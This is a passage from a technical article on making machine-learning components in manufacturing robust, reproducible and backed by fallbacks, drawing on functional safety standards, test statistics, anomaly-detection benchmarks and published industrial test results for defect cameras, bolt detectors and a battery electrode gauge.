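# Robustness, Reproducibility and Fallback Plans for AI in Safety-Critical Manufacturing

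## What the three requirements mean and how factories measure safety

Manufacturers use machine learning to inspect parts, steer production processes, plan robot movements and detect people near machines. A component is learned if its behaviour comes from training on data rather than explicit programming. During training, an algorithm adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples. In safety-critical manufacturing, where a fault can injure a worker or send a dangerous product to a customer, a learned component must meet three requirements. The first is robustness, which means it keeps working when conditions change. The second is reproducibility, which means it gives the same result again when it should. The third is a fallback plan, which keeps the process safe if the component fails, either by handing control to a simpler controller or a person, or by stopping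 the process.

A line that casts aluminium brake calipers might have four learned components. A defect camera photographs each finished caliper and rejects the cracked ones. If it passes a cracked one, nobody in the factory notices, and the harm happens months later on a road. A process controller sets the temperature of the molten metal and the pressure that drives it into the mould. A bad setting can fill a whole shift's castings with gas bubbles or spray hot metal out of the machine. A motion planner computes the path a robot arm follows to carry castings to the next station, and a bad path can make the arm hit a worker who has stepped within reach. A person detector uses a camera above the robot to stop the arm when somebody comes near, but if it misses someone, the arm keeps moving.

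Of the four systems, only the person detector exists to protect people at the machine. The other three make calipers and can cause harm while doing so. Engineers demand much more evidence for the detector because its failure removes protection that everyone nearby relies on.

### From an ethics guideline to something an engineer can test

The three requirements go back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group. One of the guidelines' seven requirements for AI systems is "technical robustness and safety", which has four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. For example, a fallback plan could have the system switch from a statistical to a rule-based procedure, or ask a human operator before continuing. Under the guidelines, a system is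 reliable if it works properly over a range of inputs and situations, and an AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. The guidelines also recommend stronger safety measures where the risk is greater.

The guidelines are voluntary, as is the self-assessment checklist that followed in July 2020. They don't specify a tolerance, a failure rate or a test length. An engineer on the caliper line has to set those, but the terms need more precise definitions first, because "reliable" and "reproducible" each cover more than one property.

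Robustness is the ability to keep performing as specified when inputs are noisy, changed, missing or manipulated. It means little until somebody writes down how much change and how much error. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, did this for an electric motor in which a neural network estimates the angle of the rotor from currents and voltages. They listed the disturbances they considered plausible, such as a sensor that reads up to 5% too high or too low, and they allowed the estimate to move by 3 degrees. With T for the undisturbed output and T(m) for the output under disturbance m, their condition is

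Pr( |T(m) − T| ≤ 3° ) ≥ 0.95 for every m in the permitted range.

The network met this condition for scaling errors, random noise and short dropouts. A constant offset in the sensor readings, even one within the permitted range, could push the network out of tolerance. The team's remedy was to add training data with such offsets and check for the remaining errors at system level. For the defect camera, a condition of the same form might require it to find 99% of cracks longer than a millimetre when the lamp gives between 80% and 110% of its normal light.

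Machine builders use "reliability" to mean how long a component works under the conditions its maker specified before it fails. A process controller that holds the melt within five degrees for 2,000 hours of ordinary production is reliable. The same controller is not robust if it fails to hold that range on the first delivery of recycled aluminium.

Reproducibility includes repeatability and training reproducibility. Repeatability means that the same trained model gives the same output for the same input. It can fail because graphics chips may add long columns of numbers in a varying order, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. If the defect camera's software scores a stored image at 0.701 and later at 0.699, and the limit for rejection is 0.700, the same caliper fails and then passes. Training reproducibility is a stronger requirement. It means that training again with the same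 data and the same recipe gives a model that behaves the same way. Suppose the supplier of the motion planner loses the trained file and trains a new one. Because the training algorithm starts from different random numbers, the new planner might score just as well on average but swing the arm past the other side of a pillar, where people walk.

Repeatability becomes useful in practice after something has gone wrong. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, a commentary on the guidelines, gives the investigation of faulty results as a reason to want it. An investigator who cannot make the person detector fail again on the recorded images will struggle to find the cause. A repeatable component can still be unsafe, however, as when a person detector misses every worker in grey overalls every time.

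### Hazards, risk and the required performance level

Machine builders measured safety numerically long before the guidelines. Their field is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It starts with a hazard, a possible source of harm such as a moving robot arm. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. The main standard for machine controls is ISO 13849-1, which the occupational safety institute of the German social accident insurance explains in a handbook (IFA, 2017). In a survey from 2012 and 2013, about 90% of 715 respondents used the standard.

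The builder first tries to design the hazard away, for instance with a slower and lighter arm. Safeguards come next, and warnings and instructions come last. A safeguard that relies on the control system performs a safety function, which is meant to prevent or reduce harm. Such a safeguard usually has a sensor, decision logic and an actuator. On the caliper line, these are the camera, the computer that runs the person detector, and the drives that halt the arm. All three have to work, so engineers add up their failure rates, and the highest rate largely determines the total.

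The safety function brings the machine to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is under control. A Schneider Electric glossary quotes the definition from IEC 61511-1, a standard for the process industry: "State of the process when safety is achieved". This definition is nearly circular, and the hard part is deciding which state is safe for a given machine.

How dependable the safety function has to be follows from three two-way choices about the hazard, made as if the safety function did not exist. Injury counts as serious if it is normally irreversible, and as slight if it heals. Exposure counts as frequent if somebody enters the danger zone more often than once every 15 minutes; otherwise it counts as seldom, provided the time inside stays below a twentieth of the machine's operating time. The last choice is whether a worker could get out of the way. IFA counts only what the worker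 can physically do here, since any help from the electronics might fail too. The answers lead to a required performance level, or PL, from a to e:

| Injury | Exposure | Worker can avoid harm | Worker can hardly avoid harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent | d | e |

The caliper robot can break a skull, and it moves too fast to dodge. Its person detector needs PL d if a worker goes in three times a shift for a minute to clear a jam, and PL e if the worker loads the arm by hand every minute. IFA's worked example is a paper-cutting guillotine, on which the operator's hands go under a clamp and a knife in every cycle. IFA assigns PL e to all six of the guillotine's safety functions.

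The method lets the designer go down one level if a dangerous event is unlikely, for example because similar machines have a good accident record. IFA declined to do so for the guillotine. Comparable guillotines had few accidents, but their safety functions ran at PL e, so the record doesn't show that PL d would have been enough. The same reasoning applies to any factory that points to its clean record. *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of the ISO standard, acknowledges that the choices in the method are partly a matter of judgement. Two competent assessors can disagree about whether a worker could jump clear, and this can change the result by a whole level.

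Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failure rates, where the rate is the average frequency, per hour, of failures that leave the safety function unable to protect. General functional safety standards use a parallel scale of safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. IFA gives the correspondence, and the last column shows each band's upper limit in years of continuous operation.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
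|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 | 1,142 years |

SIL 4 does not occur in machinery. It belongs to installations with higher risks.

Designers cannot run a relay for 1,142 years to prove PL e, so they calculate the failure rate from data that manufacturers publish for relays, valves and sensors. The calculation gives credit for self-tests and for a second channel that still works when the first has failed. Designers must also show that a single cause, such as heat or dirt, will not disable both channels together. These steps address random hardware faults, which strike individual parts unpredictably but occur at a steady rate across a large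 population of parts. Software faults have no such rate, because a wrong line in a program is there from the day it is written. IFA classes such an error as a systematic fault, along with errors of dimensioning and logic. The calculation alone therefore cannot establish any level. The developer must also use methods that keep systematic faults out, and these methods get stricter as the level rises.

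### When stopping is safe and when it is not

The safe state for most machines is standstill, and IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. *Stop Categories*, a manual page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes them. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled halt and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but keeps the drives powered. Drive manufacturers offer matching functions called safe torque off, safe stop 1 and safe stop 2.

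Universal Robots cuts the power to the arm, a category 0 stop, when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related controls have a fault. Each joint then brakes as hard as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path, according to the company's *Glossary*. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path. If the arm is moving between a worker and a furnace door, stopping slightly later in a known place may do less damage than cutting the power immediately. A category 2 stop allows a quick restart, but the motors stay powered, so something has to monitor that the arm stays still.

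Other machines become dangerous when they stop. A vertical axis without power falls unless a brake holds it. IFA's guillotine has springs that push the knife and the clamp back up, because a hand caught under them would stay trapped if the machine only stopped. An induction furnace full of molten aluminium still needs cooling water for its coil after the electricity fails. For such equipment, the designer has to specify separately what happens with power and without it.

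This distinction determines which fallbacks are possible. If the motion planner on the caliper line produces nonsense, the arm can stop, and the factory loses some minutes of production. If the process controller produces nonsense, the melt is still hot and something has to keep controlling it. That substitute can be a simpler controller with fixed settings or an operator with enough time and information to take over, but it has to be ready in advance.

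### Why software assurance does not carry over

People trust ordinary safety software because of how it is built. Developers write a specification, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, review the code, and run tests until every statement or branch has executed. Standards accept this process in place of a failure rate. Scholz and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, sets numerical limits for hardware but prescribes methods for software, such as coding rules, static analysis and deliberate fault injection. Machinery standards take much the same approach.

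A learned component undermines this procedure at its first step, because nobody can specify in pixels what a person looks like. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, the training data take the place of the specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Developers rely on smoothness to fill the gaps, meaning that an input between two known ones should get an answer between theirs, but some learning methods do not behave that way.

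Code coverage also fails, because the program that runs a neural network is short and consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. A single photograph of an empty floor executes practically all of it. The tester learns nothing from this about whether the network recognises a crouching worker, since that depends on millions of numerical weights that no reviewer can read as statements about people. Mathematical proof helps only a little. The National Academies describe methods that certify a network against small, precisely defined changes to an image, but these do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

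The errors are also systematic, in that a model that misses a defect in an image will miss it again when given the same image. The study mentions a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background, so it would have misclassified dogs in snow. But the misses look random from the factory floor, because nobody knows which feature of the scene causes them or when it will appear. Scholz and colleagues describe such weaknesses as often lacking a clear deterministic cause.

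This affects two habits of safety engineering. The first is duplication. Two cameras side by side protect against a broken lens, but if both feed the same network, both may miss the man in grey overalls. Checking successive frames has the same flaw, because he is wearing the same overalls in each one and the misses are therefore not independent. If they were, a detector that misses a person in 5% of frames and takes ten frames a second would overlook somebody for a full second only about once in ten trillion times.

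The second habit, treating a failure rate as a property of the part alone, does not suit learned components, whose failure rates also depend on their surroundings. If 1% of the staff wear grey and the company then issues grey overalls to everyone, the detector's failure rate rises steeply, although the detector itself has not changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a component receives in use and the data it was trained on. The National Academies list rare cases becoming common as one of its causes, because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to improve it on frequent ones.

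### How many hours without a failure

If testing has to carry the argument, the amount of testing matters, and a short calculation gives it. Suppose dangerous failures arrive independently at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−pT).

A component with a failure rate of p per hour has probability e^(−pT) of running for T hours without a failure. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives pT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so T ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if a component runs for 3/p hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p. The confidence describes the test, which a component with a true failure rate of p or higher would pass at most 5% of the time.

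The person detector on the caliper line must meet PL d, so its rate of dangerous misses has to be below one per million hours. Demonstrating this takes 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous miss, or about 342 years on one machine. With a hundred machines, it would take three and a half years. If one dangerous miss occurs, the requirement grows to about 4.7 million hours. For PL e, the requirement is 30 million hours without a dangerous miss.

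Strictly, the PL bands apply to hardware faults, not to a network's misses. But either can lead to the arm hitting a worker, and no better scale for comparing them is in general use.

Even the figure of 342 years depends on two assumptions that can easily fail in a factory. The hours must be independent. A hundred cameras that run the same model in a hundred similar halls share blind spots, and if none of the halls has a worker in grey, the hundredth camera adds very little evidence. The hours must also be representative of later use, with the same mix of lighting, clothing and behaviour. Above all, they must include people, because hours of watching an empty floor don't show whether the system misses workers. If workers approach the robot 20 times an hour, the target of one in a million per hour allows one miss in 20 million approaches, and 3 million hours contain 60 million approaches.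 The factory could collect approaches faster by staging them with volunteers, but volunteers who know they are in a test do not trip, crouch behind a pallet or come in carrying a sheet of metal.

An out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, may not fully make up for unrepresentative hours. Scholz and colleagues tested four detectors on their motor, and none met the requirements for every type of disturbance. The National Academies add that the accuracy of such detectors depends on whether the known types of novel input resemble future ones, which nobody can establish before the system goes into use.

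The last assumption is that the model does not change. After retraining, the count goes back to zero unless the developer can show that the new model behaves like the old one, which is why reproducible training is valuable. Smaller changes also matter. Scholz and colleagues had to round the numbers in their trained network to run it on the motor's control chip. This changed its outputs slightly, so they checked the difference against a limit before accepting the converted network.

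A single factory will therefore hardly ever prove PL d for a learned component by running it. Builders can instead give the component a less critical role. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades learned components by their use and by how well engineers can verify them, and European machinery law imposes duties for some of those uses. On the caliper line, a conventional laser scanner with published failure data could stop the arm at PL d. The learned person detector would then only slow the arm while somebody is still some metres away, so that the scanner seldom has to stop it. If the detector missed someone, the scanner would still stop the arm, and the line would lose a few minutes of production.

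## Defect inspection when the light, the material or the camera changes

On the caliper line, a laser scanner can back up the person detector, but there is no later check to stop a cracked caliper that the defect camera passes. If the camera rejects sound calipers, the factory scraps them or pays someone to reinspect them. How often it makes either mistake depends on how closely the current parts and images resemble the training data.

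Factories rarely publish how their inspection systems perform when the light, the material or the camera changes. *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026) is an exception. It describes tests of six industrial AI systems by HVM Catapult, a British network of manufacturing research centres. Three of the systems inspect parts: a camera for woven fabric, a bolt detector and an ultrasound reader. The studies were small and were published without sample sizes. HVM Catapult also offers such testing to companies, so it has an interest in showing that testing finds problems. But the reported failures are specific, and larger public benchmarks show similar ones.

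### Woven fabric

Woven composites are used in aircraft, cars and wind turbines. A camera inspection system has to find broken fibres in a texture that varies even in good cloth, and pictures of defects are scarce. The testers therefore chose PatchCore, an anomaly detector that learns only from pictures of good material and flags whatever differs from them. It reached an AUROC of 96% for whole images and about 81% for individual pixels.

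AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defective items caught against the share of good items falsely flagged, as the threshold for rejection moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = Pr( a random defective item scores higher than a random good item ).

Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. At image level, the comparison is between whole pictures, so a picture of defective fabric scored higher than a picture of good fabric 96 times in 100. At pixel level, the comparison is between single pixels, so the figure measures whether the high scores fall on the defect.

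HVM Catapult concludes from the gap between the two figures that the model may be flagging images of defective parts because of something other than the defect, such as background noise. An operator who checks the highlighted spot and finds sound cloth there may then pass the defective part.

The last test used new examples of acceptable cloth. HVM Catapult gives no figure for the result, but says the model reacted very poorly without retraining or refinement. A routine change of material batch could have caused enough false alarms to stop production.

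### How PatchCore works

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore. The sizes below come from *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026), which presents a smaller version built for ordinary factory hardware.

1. A neural network that has already learned from everyday photographs converts each picture of a good part into a grid of 784 patches. It describes each patch, together with its neighbours, by 1,536 numbers called features. PatchCore takes these from the middle layers of the network, because the last layers are too specialised in recognising everyday objects.
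2. The features go into a memory bank. A few hundred pictures yield about 200,000 entries, so PatchCore keeps 1% of them. It repeatedly picks the entry farthest from those it has already kept, which preserves the unusual kinds of good patch.
3. For a new part, PatchCore computes the features in the same way and measures the distance from each patch to the nearest entries in the bank.
4. The largest of these distances becomes the score of the picture. In the basic form, for a picture x with patches p and a bank with entries m, s(x) = max over p of ( min over m of ‖p − m‖ ).
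5. The system rejects the part if the score reaches a threshold. Abbas and colleagues set theirs at the score that 90% of the good training pictures stay below.

This procedure makes no reference to defects. A large distance means only that the bank holds nothing similar, which is true of both a broken fibre and sound cloth woven from a glossier yarn.

Suppose good cloth scores between 2 and 3, torn cloth scores 5, and the threshold is 3.1. A new yarn then adds 1 to the distance of every patch. Good cloth now scores between 3 and 4, and the system rejects nearly all of it. Torn cloth scores 6, still higher than good cloth, so the AUROC on the new batch is as high as before and would not reveal the problem on its own. Scoring each picture by its maximum patch distance makes the problem worse, because one unfamiliar patch can get a picture rejected even when the other 783 are familiar.

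In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) measured a jump in false alarms with a detector that scores image patches by their nearest neighbours in a bank of good patches. At the threshold used, 5% of good bottles raised a false alarm in clean pictures, and all good bottles did after Muhamath added random noise.

### Bolts in the wrong light

The second system checks assemblies for the defence and aerospace company Thales. A depth camera captures the work, and an object detector called EfficientDet draws a box around each bolt it finds. Unlike PatchCore, EfficientDet was trained on labelled examples of bolts.

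The detector scored 81.9% on mean average precision (mAP). In this test, a box counted as correct if the area it shared with a hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The tester ranks all boxes by the detector's confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real bolts found so far). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes of object, so it is not the percentage of bolts found. It also combines two errors with very different consequences. If the detector overlooks a bolt, it reports a gap and somebody checks, but if it mistakes a shadow for a bolt, an incomplete assembly passes inspection.

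The testers then sorted the images by their conditions:

| Condition | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Bright lighting | 83% |
| Normal sharpness | 98% |
| Overexposure | 26% |
| Normal contrast | 28% |

These falls must be relative, because 81.9 cannot drop by 98 points. If they refer to mAP, the detector kept about 14% in bright light and less than 2% on images of normal sharpness. It is strange for a detector to fail on normal images, and HVM Catapult does not explain why this one did. One possible cause is that the training images were mostly blurred, so sharp ones were unfamiliar.

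The report gives this group of tests a single score of 81%, although the four conditions in the table would average 41%. If the score is a plain average, reaching 81% would take eight or nine more conditions with no loss at all. Sun through a roof window can last all afternoon, and for those hours the relevant figure is the 83% fall. A manager who saw only 81.9% for accuracy and 81% for changing conditions might conclude that the light hardly matters. HVM Catapult, however, looked past the summary score and judged the system unsafe for production.

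The testers also attacked the detector with altered images. Random noise did not reduce its accuracy. An attack confined to one patch of the picture didn't either, but at the strength tested, 0.01, the change was probably much fainter than a printed sticker would be. Gradient attacks did far more damage. They use the neural network's gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the error. Projected gradient descent changes the picture in many small steps in that direction, keeping it within a permitted distance of the original. It cut accuracy by between 33.3% and 66.7%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, cut it by 66.7%.

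Losses of exactly one third and two thirds suggest that the testers used very few images, perhaps three, so the percentages are rough. The contrast with random noise is still informative, because it shows that a detector can withstand ordinary sensor noise and fail on a much fainter change computed to fool it. In a factory, an attacker would need the model or a good copy of it, and a way to alter images between the camera and the computer. An intruder with that much access could often overwrite the result instead. Changes in lighting are a more urgent problem for most plants, though a defence supplier has more reason than most to expect sabotage.

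### Ultrasound on another ply

The third system reads ultrasound measurements of composite parts. A probe sends a pulse into the part and records the echoes over time, and a flaw produces its own echo. One neural network decides whether a defect is present and another estimates its depth. The models worked only on the ply, or layer material, they were trained on. HVM Catapult tried splitting the data in several ways but could not get the models to work on a different ply.

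The ultrasound reader passed its explanation tests, which estimate how much each part of the signal contributes to the answer. Echoes from flaws counted towards "defect" and echoes from sound material counted against it, as an inspector would expect. The bolt detector scored 100% on a similar test because its answers depended on the pixels that showed bolts. Both systems used the right evidence but still failed when conditions changed. A different ply can absorb and reflect sound differently, so a network may use the correct echo but misclassify it because its strength has changed. An explanation test can expose a model that relies on the background, as the pixel-level figure may have done for the fabric camera, but passing one is not evidence of robustness.

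### Larger tests under changed lighting

Researchers have long compared anomaly detectors on MVTec AD, a collection of 15 products and textures photographed under controlled conditions. Roth and colleagues reached an image-level AUROC of 99.6% on it in 2021, which left little room for improvement. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents a much harder successor with eight inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images. It includes transparent vials, shiny cans, overlapping walnuts and very small defects.

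The test has two secret parts. One shows the objects in the same light as the training pictures, and the other shows the same scenes in a random mix of familiar and new lighting. A server holds the correct answers, so developers cannot freely tune their systems on them. The score is the pixel-level F1, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of marked pixels that are defective and recall R is the share of defective pixels that are marked. Unlike AUROC, F1 requires the developer to commit to a threshold.

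*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 competition on this dataset. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026), an entry for the 2026 competition, appears to have the highest scores to date. It also uses a memory bank, but computes the features with a much larger network.

| Method | F1, training light | F1, mixed light | Relative loss |
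|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (baseline) | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| MSFlow (baseline) | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| ISVL (2025 winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

The best methods' average scores now drop little when the light changes, unlike those of several baselines. These averages are still low in either light, and scores vary widely between products. SuperADD scored 88% on fabric in the training light and 86% in mixed light, but on cans it fell from 12% to 0.4%.

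PatchCore's 3.7% is probably due more to its threshold than to its features. On a measure that averages over many thresholds, it scored 41.9% with high-resolution images, according to figures collected in *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026). Liang and Osorio Rivera obtained a lower score, 34.5%, for INP-Former, a newer detector that several of the 2025 entries built on.

Liang and Osorio Rivera also separated the effect of lighting from the effect of parts that are harder to inspect. They retrained INP-Former on each dataset and got an image-level AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public part of MVTec AD 2. Most of that fall was not due to lighting, since the model scored only 68.2% in regular light alone. Underexposure lowered this to 64.2%, and overexposure made almost no difference. They had only 4 to 12 good images per product and lighting condition, so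 differences of a few points mean little. Even on MVTec AD, INP-Former missed about a third of the 250 smallest defects when the threshold was two standard deviations above the average score of good parts.

A change of background can also make detectors less accurate. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD with new backgrounds behind the same objects. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points on it.

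### What a false-alarm rate means for a day's production

None of these scores measures how many parts someone will have to inspect. Suppose the caliper line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 50 (0.5%) are defective. The camera catches 98% of the defects and falsely flags 3% of the 9,950 good parts. After a change of alloy supplier, the new surface finish raises the false alarm rate to 40%, while the detection rate stays the same.

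| | Normal material | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts found | 49 | 49 |
| Defective parts missed | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | about 299 | 3,980 |
| Flagged parts that are defective | 1 in 7 | 1 in 82 |
| Review time at 20 seconds a part | 1.9 hours | 22.4 hours |

Even on a normal day, six of every seven alarms are false, because good parts outnumber defective ones 199 to 1. After the change, there are too many alarms for one reviewer to check in a day. Somebody will probably raise the alarm threshold to keep the line running, and the system will then miss more defects too.

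The 3% is optimistic for a detector like the one that inspected the fabric. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, measured how many good parts a detector passes when its threshold lets 2% of the defective ones through, as in the example. Across eight datasets, PatchCore passed between 16.5% and 67.3% of the good parts. Even the best result, with an AUROC of 95.5%, close to the fabric camera's 96%, meant false alarms on almost a third of the good parts. On the caliper line, that would be about 3,250 false alarms a day without any change of material.

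### Fixing the conditions or widening the data

The cheapest remedy is to document and enforce the operating range, meaning the conditions under which the system has been tested. A light sensor beside the defect camera can stop automatic inspection when the lamp leaves the range of 80% to 110% of normal. For the ultrasound reader, the range is one ply, and the operator has to confirm it before each job. The Thales detector scored 90% for documentation, yet its documents did not state the permitted lighting, exposure and contrast, which an operator would have needed. However, an operating range covers only the conditions somebody thought to measure, so a light sensor would not detect a new surface finish.

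More varied training images widen the range of conditions a model can handle. Roming and colleagues multiplied the brightness of their training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2, which may be one reason SuperADD lost so little performance in mixed light. However, *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones. Dimming an image in software, for example, does not move the reflections on a curved metal surface the way a different lamp would.

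A new material usually needs new pictures, because nobody can simulate a yarn that the supplier has not made yet. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested an INP-Former model trained on one collection of products on the 12 products in another, where it scored 51.5%, about chance level. After they retrained about 5% of its parameters on defect-free examples of the new products, it scored 94.4%.

A few images from a new lot can improve detection slightly. *SPARC* (2026) describes a correction that uses up to eight verified good images from the lot to estimate which differences are harmless, and removes those differences before scoring. On average over eight detector set-ups, AUROC rose from 76.2% to 80.8%, and PatchCore gained about five points. The gain is useful for so few images, but performance remains far below that on familiar material.

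Muhamath tried to do without new pictures by filtering out changes that affect many patches in a similar way. On the noisy bottle pictures, this brought false alarms from 100% back to 5%. On clean pictures of four other products, it lowered the average AUROC from 98.9% to 91.3%, because real defects can also spread over many patches in a regular pattern, and the filter removed those too.

### Flagging what is unfamiliar

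An out-of-distribution detector suits the Thales system, where an unusually bright picture is a different problem from a missing bolt. It is much less useful for noticing a new material with PatchCore, which is already an out-of-distribution detector. A second one would flag both the torn cloth and the new yarn, so it would not separate the defect from the change of material.

A new material might still be distinguishable from a defect by its pattern, since it would be expected to change the whole picture slightly, while a defect would change a small area a lot. Muhamath counted how many of a bottle picture's 256 patches made up 80% of its total deviation from the memory bank. The average was 174 for good bottles with noise, 159 for clean good bottles and 142 for defective ones. The deviation was more concentrated in defective bottles, as expected, but the difference is too small to sort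 individual parts reliably. In its test of a battery electrode gauge, HVM Catapult tried a check based on the distance from the average training input and found the readings too variable to trust.

The factory can also set two thresholds instead of one, so that a part scoring between them counts as undecided and goes to a person. HVM Catapult recommends this for the fabric, and the draft EU rule for medicines also provides for confidence thresholds. This helps with borderline parts in familiar conditions. In the earlier example, though, good cloth from the new yarn scores between 3 and 4. If the undecided band ran from 2.8 to 3.4, more than half of that cloth would score above it and be rejected without human review. A faint scratch that scores 2.5 would also pass without review.

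### The person who reviews the flags

All of this depends on the reviewer deciding correctly, and there is little evidence on whether reviewers do. HVM Catapult recommends human review for the fabric camera and the bolt detector, and reports that the ultrasound reader's review controls worked, but doesn't report how often reviewers were right. Baitieva and colleagues note that human inspectors tire and have limited attention, which is one reason factories buy cameras.

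Abbas and colleagues studied a system in which a quality engineer labels each flagged part "normal" or "defect". If the part is normal, the system adds its unfamiliar patches to PatchCore's memory bank, so similar parts pass from then on. With only ten pictures of good parts per product to start from, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a bank built from the full training set. They significantly improved results for 12 of 15 products and harmed none. This would suit a line that has just changed material. However, the researchers simulated the engineer using the dataset's own labels, so the answers were never wrong. They expect wrong answers to do the most damage when the bank is small, as it is right after a change. A single crack labelled "normal" would make the system pass similar cracks.

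On the caliper line, the number of defective parts that leave the factory depends on the missing figure, the share of defects the reviewer recognises among the flagged parts. If the reviewer recognises 90%, five of the 49 defective calipers flagged go back into the good pile, and six leave the factory instead of one. If the reviewer has 4,029 parts to check and recognises only 70%, about 16 leave. Both percentages are assumptions, but a factory can measure its own rate by adding parts with known defects to the flagged pile.

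Monitoring for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the camera's results, takes little extra work because the camera already records every score. The change of alloy supplier would show up within minutes, because the camera would flag about 20 of the first 50 parts instead of the usual two. An increase in missed defects is much harder to detect. If the camera began to miss half of the defects, the number of flags would fall from about 348 a day to 324, but it already varies by about 17 by chance. To detect this, the factory has to run parts with known defects past the camera at regular intervals. If the camera caught all of about 150 different defective parts, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it still catches at least 98% of defects.

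## Battery electrode measurement when the same input gives different readings

Running known parts past a camera is a useful check only if the system gives the same answer to the same image. WMG, HVM Catapult's centre at the University of Warwick, tested a neural network that estimates the thickness of battery electrodes from ultrasound and found that it gave different readings for the same input.

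An electrode starts as metal foil coated with active material, which heavy rollers press to an even thickness in a step called calendering. Uneven electrodes waste capacity and, in bad cases, can contribute to a short circuit inside the finished cell. Mechanical calipers and optical sensors already measure thickness, but they are expensive to install and don't measure continuously. The new gauge combines an ultrasound signal with process settings such as the pressure between the rollers. HVM Catapult estimates that the gauge could save a large battery factory €250 million to €350 million over two years by cutting scrap from 30% to 10%, although the tests assessed thickness readings, not scrap.

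The network's root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 5.74 µm and its R² was 0.727. R² compares the error with the spread σ of the true thicknesses:

R² = 1 − RMSE² / σ²

Solving for σ gives about 11 µm. A gauge that always gave the average thickness, without using the ultrasound, would therefore have an error of 11 µm. The network's error is roughly half that. The median computing time was 10.5 milliseconds, which allows a reading about every 18 mm at a foil speed of 100 metres a minute.

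| Test | Score | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 100% | Deterministic under controlled conditions; plausible response to roller pressure |
| Speed | 100% | Fast enough for the line |
| Explanation | 95% | Relied on physically sensible parts of the signal |
| Robustness | 50% | Tolerated sensor noise; failed severely without ultrasound data |
| Repeatability | 20% | Different readings for identical inputs |

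The failure without ultrasound probably occurs because the network has a fixed number of inputs, so when the probe delivers nothing, the software has to fill the empty ones, often with zeros. The network then computes a thickness from the zeros, and the result looks like any other reading. Ordinary code can catch this, because a missing signal is much easier to recognise than an unfamiliar one. The code could withhold the reading, keep the rollers at their last setting, and request a manual measurement if the signal is missing for more than a few metres of foil. HVM Catapult recommends better handling of missing data but does not specify a fallback.

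### What a coefficient of variation of 1 means

WMG repeatedly gave the network identical inputs and got readings with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 1.0. For example, readings that alternate between 0 and 300 µm have a mean of 150 µm and a coefficient of 1.

A gauge that bad could not have an error of 5.74 µm, nor could it have passed the functional tests, which required the predicted thickness to change strictly in one direction as the roller pressure rose. The figure must therefore describe a different quantity or set-up.

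It could be a different quantity. Developers often train a network to output a standardised value, which is the thickness minus the average, divided by the spread. This value is close to zero for a strip of nearly average thickness, and dividing by it makes the coefficient very large. If a strip is 1 µm thicker than average, a scatter of only 1 µm gives a coefficient of 1.0. A scatter in micrometres would have resolved this, but HVM Catapult doesn't give one. Its description of the repeatability test is the same as its description of the explanation test.

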